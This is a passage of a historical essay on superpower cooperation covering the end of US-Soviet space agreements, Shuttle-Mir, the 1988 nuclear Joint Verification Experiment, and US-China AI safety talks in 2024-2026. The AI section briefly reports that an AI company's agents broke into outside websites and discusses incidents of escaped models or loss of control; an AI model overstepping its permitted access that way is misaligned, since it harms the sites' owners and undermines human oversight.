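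The working groups were due to meet in the United States in April 1978, but the White House instead referred the plan to a review by several agencies. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was worried about technology transfer, and the administration was increasingly concerned about human rights in the Soviet Union. According to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, the White House was by then questioning whether the United States should be seen as a partner in another costly and spectacular mission. In September NASA announced that it had postponed the project indefinitely, and from December the review concentrated on how to withdraw from it.

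Morgan dates the final collapse to the invasion of Afghanistan, but Washington had already been trying to leave the plan for a year. The project's visibility, which had attracted Nixon and Ford, had become a reason to avoid it. Leonov said the 1977 agreement was "practically no longer being carried out" and that this was bound to affect scientific ties.

### What stopped in the early 1980s, and what went on

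Historians disagree about how well cooperation in space withstood these years. The National Security Archive describes it as "seemingly untouched" by the deterioration in relations, even after the invasion of Afghanistan. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, written in 1985 during the freeze, says that cooperation fell to a very low level. In December 1981 Poland's communist government declared martial law to suppress the trade union Solidarity. President Reagan responded in part by letting the space agreement expire when it came up for renewal in 1982. The table shows what happened to each main activity.

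| Activity | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shuttle–Salyut | NASA postponed it in September 1978, and it collapsed after December 1979 |
| Formal agreement of 1972 and 1977 | Lapsed in 1982 |
| Joint working groups | Disbanded after the lapse, with no new projects |
| "Cold line" for weather data | Closed in 1984 |
| Animal flights on Soviet satellites | Continued; Cosmos 1514 carried four American medical devices in 1983 |
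| Exchange of Venus data | Continued between scientists |
| Missions to Halley's Comet | Three American-built instruments flew on Soviet probes, through third countries |
| Satellite search and rescue | Continued with Canada and France under a new agreement of October 1984 |

Contacts never ceased, as the National Security Archive says, but cooperation was not "untouched", since the two countries lost their governing agreement, their working groups and their only plan for another joint flight. Most of what survived was parallel cooperation or involved several other countries. The American instruments on the Halley probes reached the Soviet Union as parts of West German and Hungarian contributions, and Moscow did not officially acknowledge the American role. By 1984 Soviet officials were saying that even exchanges between individual scientists could not continue without a government agreement.

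The space agreement also fared worse than some less glamorous agreements of the same period. The 1972 agreement on environmental protection was still in force in 1985, when one of its working groups met to discuss using satellite data in climate research, and the housing agreement survived too. Part of the difference lies in when each agreement came up for renewal, since Washington also let agreements on energy and on science and technology run out in 1982. Still, the fame of Apollo–Soyuz evidently did not save the space agreement. It may even have made ending the agreement a more attractive sanction, because people would notice.

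Reagan soon sought to revive cooperation in space. In June 1984 he announced that the United States had proposed a simulated rescue in orbit, and in October he signed a congressional resolution in favour of renewing the agreement. According to Morgan, Aviation Week reported that the rescue mission's main purpose was public relations. Soviet officials did not take up the proposal, and said that the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield, stood in the way.

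In March 1985 Reagan was preparing to publicly invite the Soviets to make another joint flight. One idea was to send the Shuttle to help repair Salyut 7, which had lost power and contact with the ground. Then Soviet guards in East Germany shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, and Reagan took the invitation out of his speech. Space cooperation could not ease the dispute, because the dispute kept Reagan from offering it. Soviet cosmonauts repaired Salyut 7 by themselves that summer.

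Talks on a new agreement began in October 1986, more than a year after Gorbachev came to power. George Shultz, the secretary of state, and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, signed it in April 1987. It listed 16 scientific projects and set up five working groups, but did not mention a joint crewed flight. The next year cooperation went much further in a more sensitive field, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

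### Shuttle–Mir and the space station

American and Russian crews did not meet again in orbit until after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev agreed in July 1991 that an American would live on the Soviet station Mir and a cosmonaut would fly on the Shuttle. In June 1992 Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, expanded the plan to include a docking between the Shuttle and Mir. In December 1993 the partners in the International Space Station, an American-led project with Europe, Japan and Canada, invited Russia to join. Sergei Krikalev became the first cosmonaut to fly on a Shuttle in February 1994, and the Shuttle first docked with Mir in June 1995.

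As in 1972, the politics came first. Planners for the first summit between President Bill Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993 were looking for dramatic ways to symbolise a new partnership, and the station offered one. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) describes the other motives. Washington wanted to give Russian rocket engineers civilian work so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran, to get Russian firms to observe the international rules on missile exports, and to bring hard currency into the Russian economy. NASA signed a $400 million contract with the Russian space agency in 1994. The partnership also helped the station in Congress. The House of Representatives had approved funding by a single vote in June 1993, and a year later, after Russia had joined, the margin was more than a hundred.

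Prestige was also on the list, in a new form. Roald Sagdeev, who had run the Soviet Union's space research institute before moving to the United States, and his colleague Michael Nacht argued in 1993 that Russia was "struggling to cling to the vestiges of its superpower status." They thought staying in space would help Russia keep its technological standing while it cut its nuclear arsenal. The two governments had considered sharing prestige as rivals in 1963 and 1975, but now the winner was offering some to the loser to give Russian nationalists less to complain about. *United States Soviet Space Cooperation* (Sagdeev and Eisenhower, 2016) nonetheless credits the "hot competition" between the rivals with producing two outstanding space programmes.

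In December 2000 the editors Logsdon and Millar brought together ten specialists on Russia and security policy to judge whether the partnership had worked. Most had no special interest in space, which makes them better judges of the partnership's wider effects than NASA's officials. The participants wrote papers and spoke without attribution. Nearly all thought the partnership had significantly affected the Russian space industry. The industry had moved from military to civilian control, opened itself to foreign business and set up offices to check its exports, and hardly any of the station's main contractors had been publicly implicated in serious breaches of the export rules. One participant disagreed, saying that the basic technology of ballistic missiles was fifty years old and available from many sources.

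The specialists found less effect beyond the industry, and the editors concluded that "the broader the context, the less the impact." NATO's expansion, its bombing of Yugoslavia and American plans for missile defence had all damaged relations despite the station. One participant expected political effects to be negligible, and another warned that "when the going gets tough, the influence of particular programs will be minimal." The more hopeful members thought the station could cushion relations when they were failing elsewhere. These are only informed opinions, since nobody had tried to measure the effects.

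The group also disagreed about the effects of treating Russia as an equal partner. Some thought it satisfied a desire for status that might otherwise turn nationalist. One participant thought it did harm, because Washington called Russia a great power and then acted in ways that showed Russia's weakness, which deepened the humiliation. Larson and Shevchenko's theory of status could fit either view, since a state that wants recognition may value a place on the station but will also notice whether others consult it about NATO.

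Since 2022, US–Russian relations have been as bad as at any time since the 1980s, but the International Space Station has kept flying. Digi24, a Romanian news site, summarises a Christian Science Monitor analysis that describes two Russians and an American leaving Baikonur together in a Soyuz despite the war in Ukraine. Shuttle–Salyut did not survive much milder disputes, probably because the two countries did not yet depend on each other in space. It was still only a plan, so Washington could abandon it with almost no loss. The station is already built and crewed, and for years Russian craft have supplied much of the thrust that keeps it in orbit while American solar arrays have supplied much of its power. Neither government can easily leave without endangering its own crew and investment.

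That bond has kept the project alive, but it did not prevent the invasion. The next projects seem likely to follow the political divisions. Russia has refused to sign the Artemis Accords, the American-led principles for exploring the Moon, and plans a lunar base with China. Andrei Ionin, a Russian space analyst quoted by Digi24, thinks distrust is now so deep that further cooperation will need new agreements on Earth first. Natan Eismont, of Russia's space research institute, still believes that agreements in space can improve the political climate.

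### What lasted from 1975

The docking mechanism lasted longest, though indirectly. NASA had stopped all work on docking systems by the late 1970s, but in the Soviet Union Vladimir Syromyatnikov kept improving the design, known as APAS-75, for the Buran shuttle. He found the original beautiful, "like blossoming tulips," but too wide for the size of its tunnel. He turned it inside out, so that the guides pointed inwards and the docking ring became larger. This made the joint stronger, widened the tunnel, and left room around the edge for electrical and hydraulic connections.

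Buran flew once, without a crew, in 1988. The docking mechanism, by then called APAS-89, went on to Mir, and under the 1994 contract Russia supplied docking equipment for both Shuttle–Mir and the new station. The American Shuttle therefore used a Soviet refinement of a concept that NASA's Caldwell Johnson had proposed in the 1960s and NASA had later dropped. Some of this would probably have happened without détente, since Buran needed a docking system regardless. But the shared origin of the design made the later joint flights easier.

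In July 1985, before the thaw had properly begun, all five men from the joint flight appeared in Washington at a tenth-anniversary symposium that called for a joint expedition to Mars. Stafford, who had commanded the Apollo crew, later led a task force that reviewed the plans for docking with Mir. According to NASA's *International Space Station Phase 1 Program Joint Final Report*, a directive of December 1994 brought his group together with a Russian panel under the academician Vladimir Utkin to advise both agencies on safety.

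The people who worked on the 1975 mission, and their successors, could resume work quickly when their governments wanted them to, but nothing in the record from 1978 to 1985 suggests that they could persuade their governments to want it. Robert Frosch, NASA's administrator, wrote to Brzezinski in July 1978 to defend the Shuttle–Salyut plan, and two months later the agency had to announce its postponement. John Yardley, who ran NASA's crewed flights, had told Congress that the 1975 mission improved relations "in our small way." That is a fair estimate if taken literally, and it is better supported than Whelan's claim that the mission pushed relations forward.

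### The proposal to repeat it with China

On the flight's fiftieth anniversary in July 2025, Swope proposed that the United States offer China a similar project. The two countries would confirm that their spacecraft can dock with each other and with China's space station, and agree on procedures for rescuing astronauts. Swope writes that the project could not settle broader differences, but might begin to lessen tensions and build trust "as Apollo-Soyuz did with the Soviets." He adds that it might also be a sweetener in a trade deal. To limit technology transfer, the project would involve only equipment and skills that China already has.

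The safety argument is the stronger part of his case. Rescue was a weak practical reason for Apollo–Soyuz, but Swope expects the benefits to grow as the United States and China try to establish a presence on the Moon. Dan Hart makes a similar proposal in the Atlantic Council's *The case for the United States and China working together in space*. He notes that a 1968 UN agreement commits countries to help astronauts in distress, but calls it hollow without practical preparation. An astronaut cannot give oxygen to a stranded colleague if the connectors do not fit and nobody knows the right pressure. Hart wants NASA and China's space agency to set up a working group on such details.

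The claim about trust is harder to defend, because American and Soviet engineers learned to trust one another while relations between their governments got worse. Apollo–Soyuz also followed a summit that had produced an arms agreement, whereas Swope would use a joint project to help bring about a settlement. Kennedy tried this in 1963, and Khrushchev did not answer.

The Wolf Amendment, named after the Virginia congressman Frank Wolf, also recalls the 1963 restriction on joint Moon landings, but it reaches much further. Congress has attached it to NASA's funding since 2011. It bars the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress specifically authorises it, or NASA certifies in advance, after consulting the FBI, that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology and will not involve officials implicated in human rights abuses. Hart wants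 Congress to repeal the amendment, arguing that it has not slowed China's space programme and has only prevented useful contact. Swope considers it a practical barrier but does not call for repeal, and says there are good reasons to be wary of China.

The restriction applies to bilateral dealings, so some work on rescue standards could go through a multinational group. American instruments reached the Soviet Halley probes in a similar way, through West Germany and Hungary.

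## The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, a joint test tied to a treaty

In the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) of August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device deep under its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the blast. There was little to see, unlike in Apollo–Soyuz, which the two governments had staged largely for an audience thirteen years earlier. They carried out the JVE to settle an argument about measurement that had kept an arms treaty unratified since 1974.

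### The dispute over yields

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974, a year before the joint flight. It limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT). A companion treaty of 1976 set the same limit for single explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation. Neither country ratified the treaties, but both said they would respect the limit.

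The United States checked Soviet tests by seismology. Typically, less than 5 percent of an explosion's energy travels away as seismic waves, which stations thousands of kilometres away can record (Lamb 1988, *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*). Analysts converted the size of a wave into a yield, using a relation they had derived from explosions of known size. The State Department put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons.

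The known explosions were American and French, and analysts had fitted the relation to the Nevada test site. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), the rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of the seismic energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits seismic waves well. A Soviet test therefore looked larger from abroad than an American test of the same yield, and an analyst who did not correct for the difference could mistake a legal explosion for a violation. Each side accused the other of cheating. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986, recalled that about 160 such claims were on file in Geneva (*Side-by-Side as Equals*, a round table of American weapons scientists, Los Alamos Science,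 1996).

The Reagan administration believed that seismic measurements taken outside the Soviet Union could not verify the treaty. From 1983 it pressed for a method called CORRTEX, which uses a cable buried next to the explosion. The Soviets favoured seismic methods and wanted to negotiate a ban on all tests. Experts from both countries began meeting in Geneva in 1986. Don Eilers of Los Alamos, who had helped develop CORRTEX, said that for a year and a half they basically looked at one another across the table.

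American specialists disagreed about how much of this dispute was technical. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that most seismologists thought newer methods would cut the uncertainty to about a factor of 1.5. If the two countries also calibrated the Soviet site by measuring explosions of known yield there, the uncertainty might fall to about 1.3. The State Department expected the same 1.3 from CORRTEX in Kazakhstan. Lamb asked why the administration needed such precision, since at that level even a 164-kiloton test would have only one chance in four of passing as legal. He found no official explanation.

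### Monitoring by scientists outside government

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet underground tests, at first until the end of the year and then through 1986. Reagan did not stop American tests. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes what its writers and their colleagues did during the Soviet halt. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that his group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences run seismic stations together around both countries' test sites. Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy and a close adviser to Gorbachev, got his government's approval over the weekend and signed.

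American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and began setting up three stations around the Soviet site. The partners also set off chemical explosions nearby to learn how well the rock carried seismic waves. One instrument clearly recorded a blast of about 10 tons from 255 kilometres away. In 1988 Soviet seismologists came to Nevada in return.

In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and his co-authors attribute the vote in large part to the Soviet display of openness. They are assessing their own project, however, and the vote had other causes, including a large American movement that had campaigned for a nuclear freeze for years. The Senate did not force an end to testing until 1992. But the stations showed, before the official talks had achieved anything,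 that Moscow would let Americans place instruments near its main test site.

### How the cable method works

An underground explosion drives a shock wave through the rock. The wave at first moves much faster than sound, and a larger explosion makes it faster. CORRTEX sends electrical pulses down a cable in a hole close to the device. As the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, the pulses return sooner, so their timing tracks the wave's position.

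Lamb gives a simplified model in which the speed of the wave, D, at a distance R from the explosion is

D = A × [1 + (T ÷ R)^1.5]

A is a constant for the type of rock, and T is a distance that grows with the cube root of the yield. In granite, A is about 2.8 kilometres per second, and T is about 20 metres for 150 kilotons. Ten metres from the device, the model gives a speed of about 10.7 kilometres per second for 150 kilotons, 14 for 300 and 8.4 for 75. Doubling the yield raises the speed by roughly a third, a difference the cable can detect. But the constants depend on the rock, so the visitors need samples and access to study the site. The long canister that holds the device can also distort the wave.

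The White House called CORRTEX a "direct" measurement in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). Lamb rejected the distinction between CORRTEX and seismic measurement, because both methods infer the yield from a signal that has travelled through rock. In practice, a seismometer can be in another country, while CORRTEX's cable requires foreign staff at the test site for about ten weeks. They watch the preparations, and their cables can pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, which carries information about the design of the device.

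### Preparing the tests

The deadlock in Geneva ended in September 1987, when George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze agreed in principle on an experiment. Reagan and Gorbachev approved it at their Washington summit in December, and the two foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement, which ran to 105 single-spaced pages, at the Moscow summit in May 1988. Both sides claimed the idea. Lamb dates it to a Soviet suggestion of April 1987, the chief American negotiator remembered it coming up over tea in Washington, and the White House called it an American initiative.

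In January 1988 twenty specialists from each country visited the other's test site. Hecker said the Americans were the first to set foot on a Soviet one. Eilers, who was among them, remembered armed guards around the hotel and nights of thirty degrees below zero. In Nevada the Soviets admired a drill that cut holes ten feet across, while their own could cut only three. They said they could not drill two deep holes as accurately as the cable method required, so the US Air Force flew a drilling rig and its crew to Kazakhstan in seven large C-5 transport aircraft.

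Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, responded by shipping two oscilloscopes to Nevada that were better than anything the Americans had there. The agreement barred both sides from using such instruments because they could record secret details of how the device performed. Eilers thought Mikhailov had sent them just to show that the Soviets had good equipment.

Each government disclosed a good deal but kept the designs of its devices secret. On 28 June they exchanged seismic records, geological data and yield estimates for five of their own past large tests. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* shows Americans and their Soviet colleagues at Semipalatinsk, standing beside the test container before it went into the ground. Soviet scientists were also in Nevada during other American tests that year. The Los Angeles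 Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that six had been at the site for three of them.

### What the measurements showed

The Americans exploded their device, code-named Kearsarge, on 17 August, and the Soviets theirs, called Shagan, on 14 September.

| | Kearsarge, Nevada | Shagan, Semipalatinsk |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear device | American | Soviet |
| Cables in the device's own hole and a second hole | Both countries | Both countries |
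| Distant seismic stations | Both countries | Both countries |
| Nearby seismic stations | Soviets reportedly used those of the unofficial project | United States planned to collect no such data of its own |

The Soviets had originally wanted each country to supply the device exploded at the other's site. The visitors would have known the yield from their design and could have checked both methods against it. The final plan gave them no independent figure, so the two governments agreed to treat the reading from the cable in the hole with the device as the true yield. The experiment could show whether the two methods agreed and whether American and Soviet cable readings agreed, but not whether the cable method was right.

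According to press reports that Lamb cites, American officials expected Kearsarge to yield about 140 kilotons, and American seismic data gave about that figure. The two American CORRTEX cables gave slightly more than 150 and slightly more than 160. If the true yield was 140 and CORRTEX was as accurate in Nevada as the State Department claimed, the chance of two readings that high was about one in 300. The Department of Energy reportedly decided to check by radiochemistry, which estimates the yield from the nuclear debris. An honest tester could evidently appear to have broken the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine note that the treaty tolerates one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year.

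Eilers remembered the results more favourably, saying that the American and Soviet cable data agreed well for Kearsarge and similarly well for Shagan. This is compatible with the press reports, because he was comparing the two sides' cable data, while the newspapers were comparing cables with seismometers. For Shagan, Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from two kinds of seismic wave, using conversion curves derived before the test.

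On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX and should allow Moscow to accept it, according to another statement from the Reagan Library. The administration had wanted the experiment to persuade the Soviets to accept its method, and it declared success before anyone could have properly analysed the second test.

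### From the experiment to the treaty

Reagan had hoped to see the treaty ratified before he left office in January 1989, but the negotiations took until May 1990. The two sides still had to agree on advance notice of tests and on the presence of foreign staff. They also designed devices to stop the sensing cables from picking up secret information. Mikhailov, by then a deputy minister, spent three days on these details in October 1990.

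The governments signed a new verification protocol in June 1990. The Senate approved the treaty that September, and it came into force in December, more than sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. Scientists from Moscow later used the cable method in Nevada, including on a 1992 test called Junction, one of the last American tests.

The experiment could hardly have taken place without the political change under Gorbachev. The same experts had discussed the same proposals in Geneva without progress until their foreign ministers intervened. At the Washington summit that approved the experiment, Reagan and Gorbachev also signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of land-based missiles. By then Gorbachev had accepted foreign instruments near his test site and foreign inspectors at his missile bases.

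Even so, the experiment gave the American government a way to drop the single objection on which it had based its refusal to ratify, that it could not measure Soviet tests well enough. It also gave the negotiators procedures they had already tried. In July 1988 the two teams compared their laboratory measurements of shock waves in the rock and found, to their relief, that the results matched. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) states that the experiment "facilitated progress on arms control agreements", which is fair for this treaty but harder to show for any other.

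The treaty changed little about the weapons, since both countries had observed the limit since 1976. Lamb had also warned that CORRTEX could not help police a complete ban, because it works only within metres of an explosion that the tester has announced. Congress halted American tests in 1992, within two years of ratification, and the method lost most of its purpose. The new openness about yields was more useful. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of some past explosions at Semipalatinsk, and Ringdal (1989) used them to check seismic estimates made in Norway.

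### How it compares with Apollo–Soyuz

The JVE included some ceremony. Officials raised the Soviet flag over the Nevada site and drew up an itinerary for journalists covering Kearsarge. Failure would also have been embarrassing, and Hecker hoped the device would go off and stay under the limit. But an underground explosion offered television nothing like the handshake in orbit, and neither government gained much prestige from it.

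In 1975 NASA had to rely on Soviet explanations for most of what it knew about Soyuz, but in 1988 each side used its own instruments to measure something the other had strong reasons to hide. In other respects the JVE resembled parallel cooperation, since each country supplied its own device, ran its own equipment and exchanged the data.

The biggest difference was what each government could do with the result. The 1972 agreement promised a joint flight, and once the crews had flown, neither country owed the other another one. Reagan later let the space agreement lapse. The JVE resolved a question on which a signed treaty depended. A good result gave American officials a reason to send that treaty to the Senate, and ratification legally obliged each side to let the other measure its tests.

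Relations worsened after Apollo–Soyuz and improved after the JVE, but Gorbachev's policies explain the improvement much better than the two nuclear tests do. The contacts between scientists are easier to compare. Mikhailov called them the experiment's main result. He told Eilers that he had once sat on a committee that chose American cities as targets, and that "it makes a big difference now that I can place faces at those targets." In 1990 he invited American weapons scientists to Arzamas-16, the secret city where the Soviets had built their first atomic bomb. He later held real power as Russia's minister of atomic energy, unlike Konstantin Bushuyev, the Soviet director of the 1975 project.

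Still, the scientists could not persuade Washington on their own. In *A visit to Russia's secret nuclear labs*, Hecker writes that he got little support for joint work until the second half of 1991, when the Soviet Union was breaking up and President Bush feared that its weapons experts might take their knowledge elsewhere. The laboratories then worked together for more than twenty years, on basic physics and on guarding nuclear material, until relations worsened again. Both governments sent delegations to Nevada in 2013 for the experiment's 25th anniversary. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, neither government marked the 30th, but veterans in the Russian weapons city of Snezhinsk wrote to Hecker to congratulate their American colleagues.

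## What the United States and China have agreed on AI safety, 2024–2026

Between May 2024 and November 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI), to keep people in charge of certain military decisions and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. They have published very little about how any of this would work, and they have signed no treaty on AI. By contrast, the American and Soviet scientists who measured each other's nuclear tests in 1988 helped bring into force a treaty that their governments had signed fourteen years earlier.

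### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two sides issued no joint statement. Afterwards the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. Since October 2022 these had included limits on exports of the most advanced chips, which companies need to train and run the largest AI systems. Beijing believed the United States was trying to slow China down while also seeking to discuss safety.

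Biden and Xi went a little further on 16 November 2024, when they met in Lima during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. The promise did not cover AI systems that might detect an attack or advise a leader how to respond. Neither government offered the other a way to check its compliance. Biden left office two months later, and the Geneva talks never had a second round.

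### The Beijing and Washington summits of 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The following week, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that the two governments would begin a dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) describes a wider agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability." Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, found that the two governments' accounts used this phrase differently, with Washington "advertising deals" and Beijing advertising a doctrine.

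By July the two governments were planning an AI dialogue for Xi's return visit in September. According to Asia Times (2026), the agenda was to include the risks of the most capable models and the protection of intellectual property.

The first round took place in the United States just before the summit, during trade talks. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the delegations. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). China's commerce ministry described the round as the two countries' first dialogue on AI, apparently not counting the 2024 talks in Geneva. Diplomats and security officials had run those talks, while the officials negotiating over tariffs led this round.

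After the summit, the Chinese foreign ministry, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and to set up a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again in November. The White House described the outcome in similar terms but called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

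A channel for incidents had an obvious use that autumn, because the American company OpenAI had acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had broken into outside websites. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, said that if such agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking. He called a hotline "a step in the right direction."

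### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the talks were meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents.

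He also expected the two countries to compare how they test their most capable models before release and how they keep human judgment in command. The September announcements had not mentioned this subject, and the countries had not agreed to such an exchange. It would involve less cooperation than a joint test, because each side could describe its methods without letting the other watch them in use. It would be parallel cooperation, like the exchange of weather data that Dryden and Blagonravov arranged in 1962.

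Bessent then warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, whose interests and methods would not always match.

### The Shenzhen summit and the second round

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should jointly guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control." The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but no timetable.

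The American side claimed more. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, says he gave no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would start. This was still a change for Trump, who in September had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

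Bessent was more specific about military AI, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." These promises differ, because the first would cover an air-defence gun that fires on incoming missiles without waiting for an operator, and the second probably would not. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both versions. Either would extend the 2024 statement beyond nuclear weapons, but Xi's reported words are too general to confirm which one he accepted, if either.

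The summit did not replace the second round of the dialogue. On 21 November the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the second round for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade negotiations. On 24 November the Chinese news site Caixin still described the round as due that month.

### What the agreements cover

The table sets out the position as of 24 November 2026.

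| Subject | What the governments have announced | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision to use them (November 2024) | Any means of checking |
| Other military uses | Human involvement, according to Bessent (November 2026) | Which operations count, and what a human must do |
| Incident channel | Agreement to set one up (September 2026) | What counts as an incident, who answers, and how quickly each side must warn the other |
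| Dialogue | One round held, a second set for 27 November | Whether it will produce rules |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of practices | Any commitment to exchange them |
| "Joint guardrails" | Agreed, according to Trump | Their content |
| Limits on developing AI | None | Whether either side would consider them |

The incident channel is the most practical item, but the September announcements did not specify what would trigger its use or which body would run it. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. Each would need different experts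 in both countries. A channel for all three might carry accusations as well as warnings, since one country could have stolen the other's model.

In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited people close to the Chinese negotiators and proposed three tasks for the November round of US–China AI talks. The two countries would first agree on grades of risk, including what counts as a severe loss of control over a model. They would then decide which incidents to report, how fast and with what information, and what should happen if a government failed to report one. Finally, they would place AI in a broader framework that gave China a full part and let more countries speak.

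The second task would be the hardest. A government that reports an escaped model admits that one of its companies has failed, and it may also reveal how advanced the model was. According to Blagonravov, Soviet officials were slow to send weather pictures in 1965 because the pictures were poor. An AI incident would be far more embarrassing, and a government could convince itself that the event fell just below the threshold. Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion that silence should have consequences is therefore sensible, but neither government has announced any.

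### How each government speaks of leadership

Trump describes AI as a race that one country will win. On 20 November he said the United States was first and China second, and added, "Whoever wins SI wins", referring to "super intelligence", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In the same remarks he presented the two countries as the only leading players and said they could build safeguards together.

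The two governments differ over what to call the technology. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a possible future AI that far surpasses human abilities, whereas Trump uses it for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the White House's claim that the leaders had agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Reuters reported that Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and the Chinese foreign ministry kept "AI" in the names of both the channel and the dialogue. In November Trump told reporters that Xi liked the phrase, but Xi says "artificial intelligence" in Xinhua's account of their meeting.

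A Chinese official who used Trump's word would be accepting an American president's description of the field and, since Trump speaks of winning it, of the prize. The dispute over the name is therefore some evidence that prestige is at stake, but it is weak, because Trump may simply like the phrase and the Chinese may be showing ordinary diplomatic caution. The solution resembles the one from 1975, when the Americans and Soviets each put their own spacecraft first in the name of the joint flight.

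Chinese officials base their claims to standing on rank and responsibility. Xi told Trump that they were exploring how China and the United States could get along "as two major countries", a phrase that treats them as equals. In July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing its lead. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South. If Washington did ask, China gained standing by agreeing to meet. Larson and Shevchenko would probably call this creativity, since China presents itself as the country that brings others together to govern AI. The term fits only partly, because Chinese companies are also trying to catch up in chips and models.

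Xi met Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, a gesture Trump called "a big win." The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* says Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), analysts judged that Trump had few concrete gains from three summits, while Xi had strengthened his position as a statesman who could bring the American and Russian presidents together. Both leaders gained some prestige from the meeting without having to achieve anything on AI, and in that limited sense they shared it.

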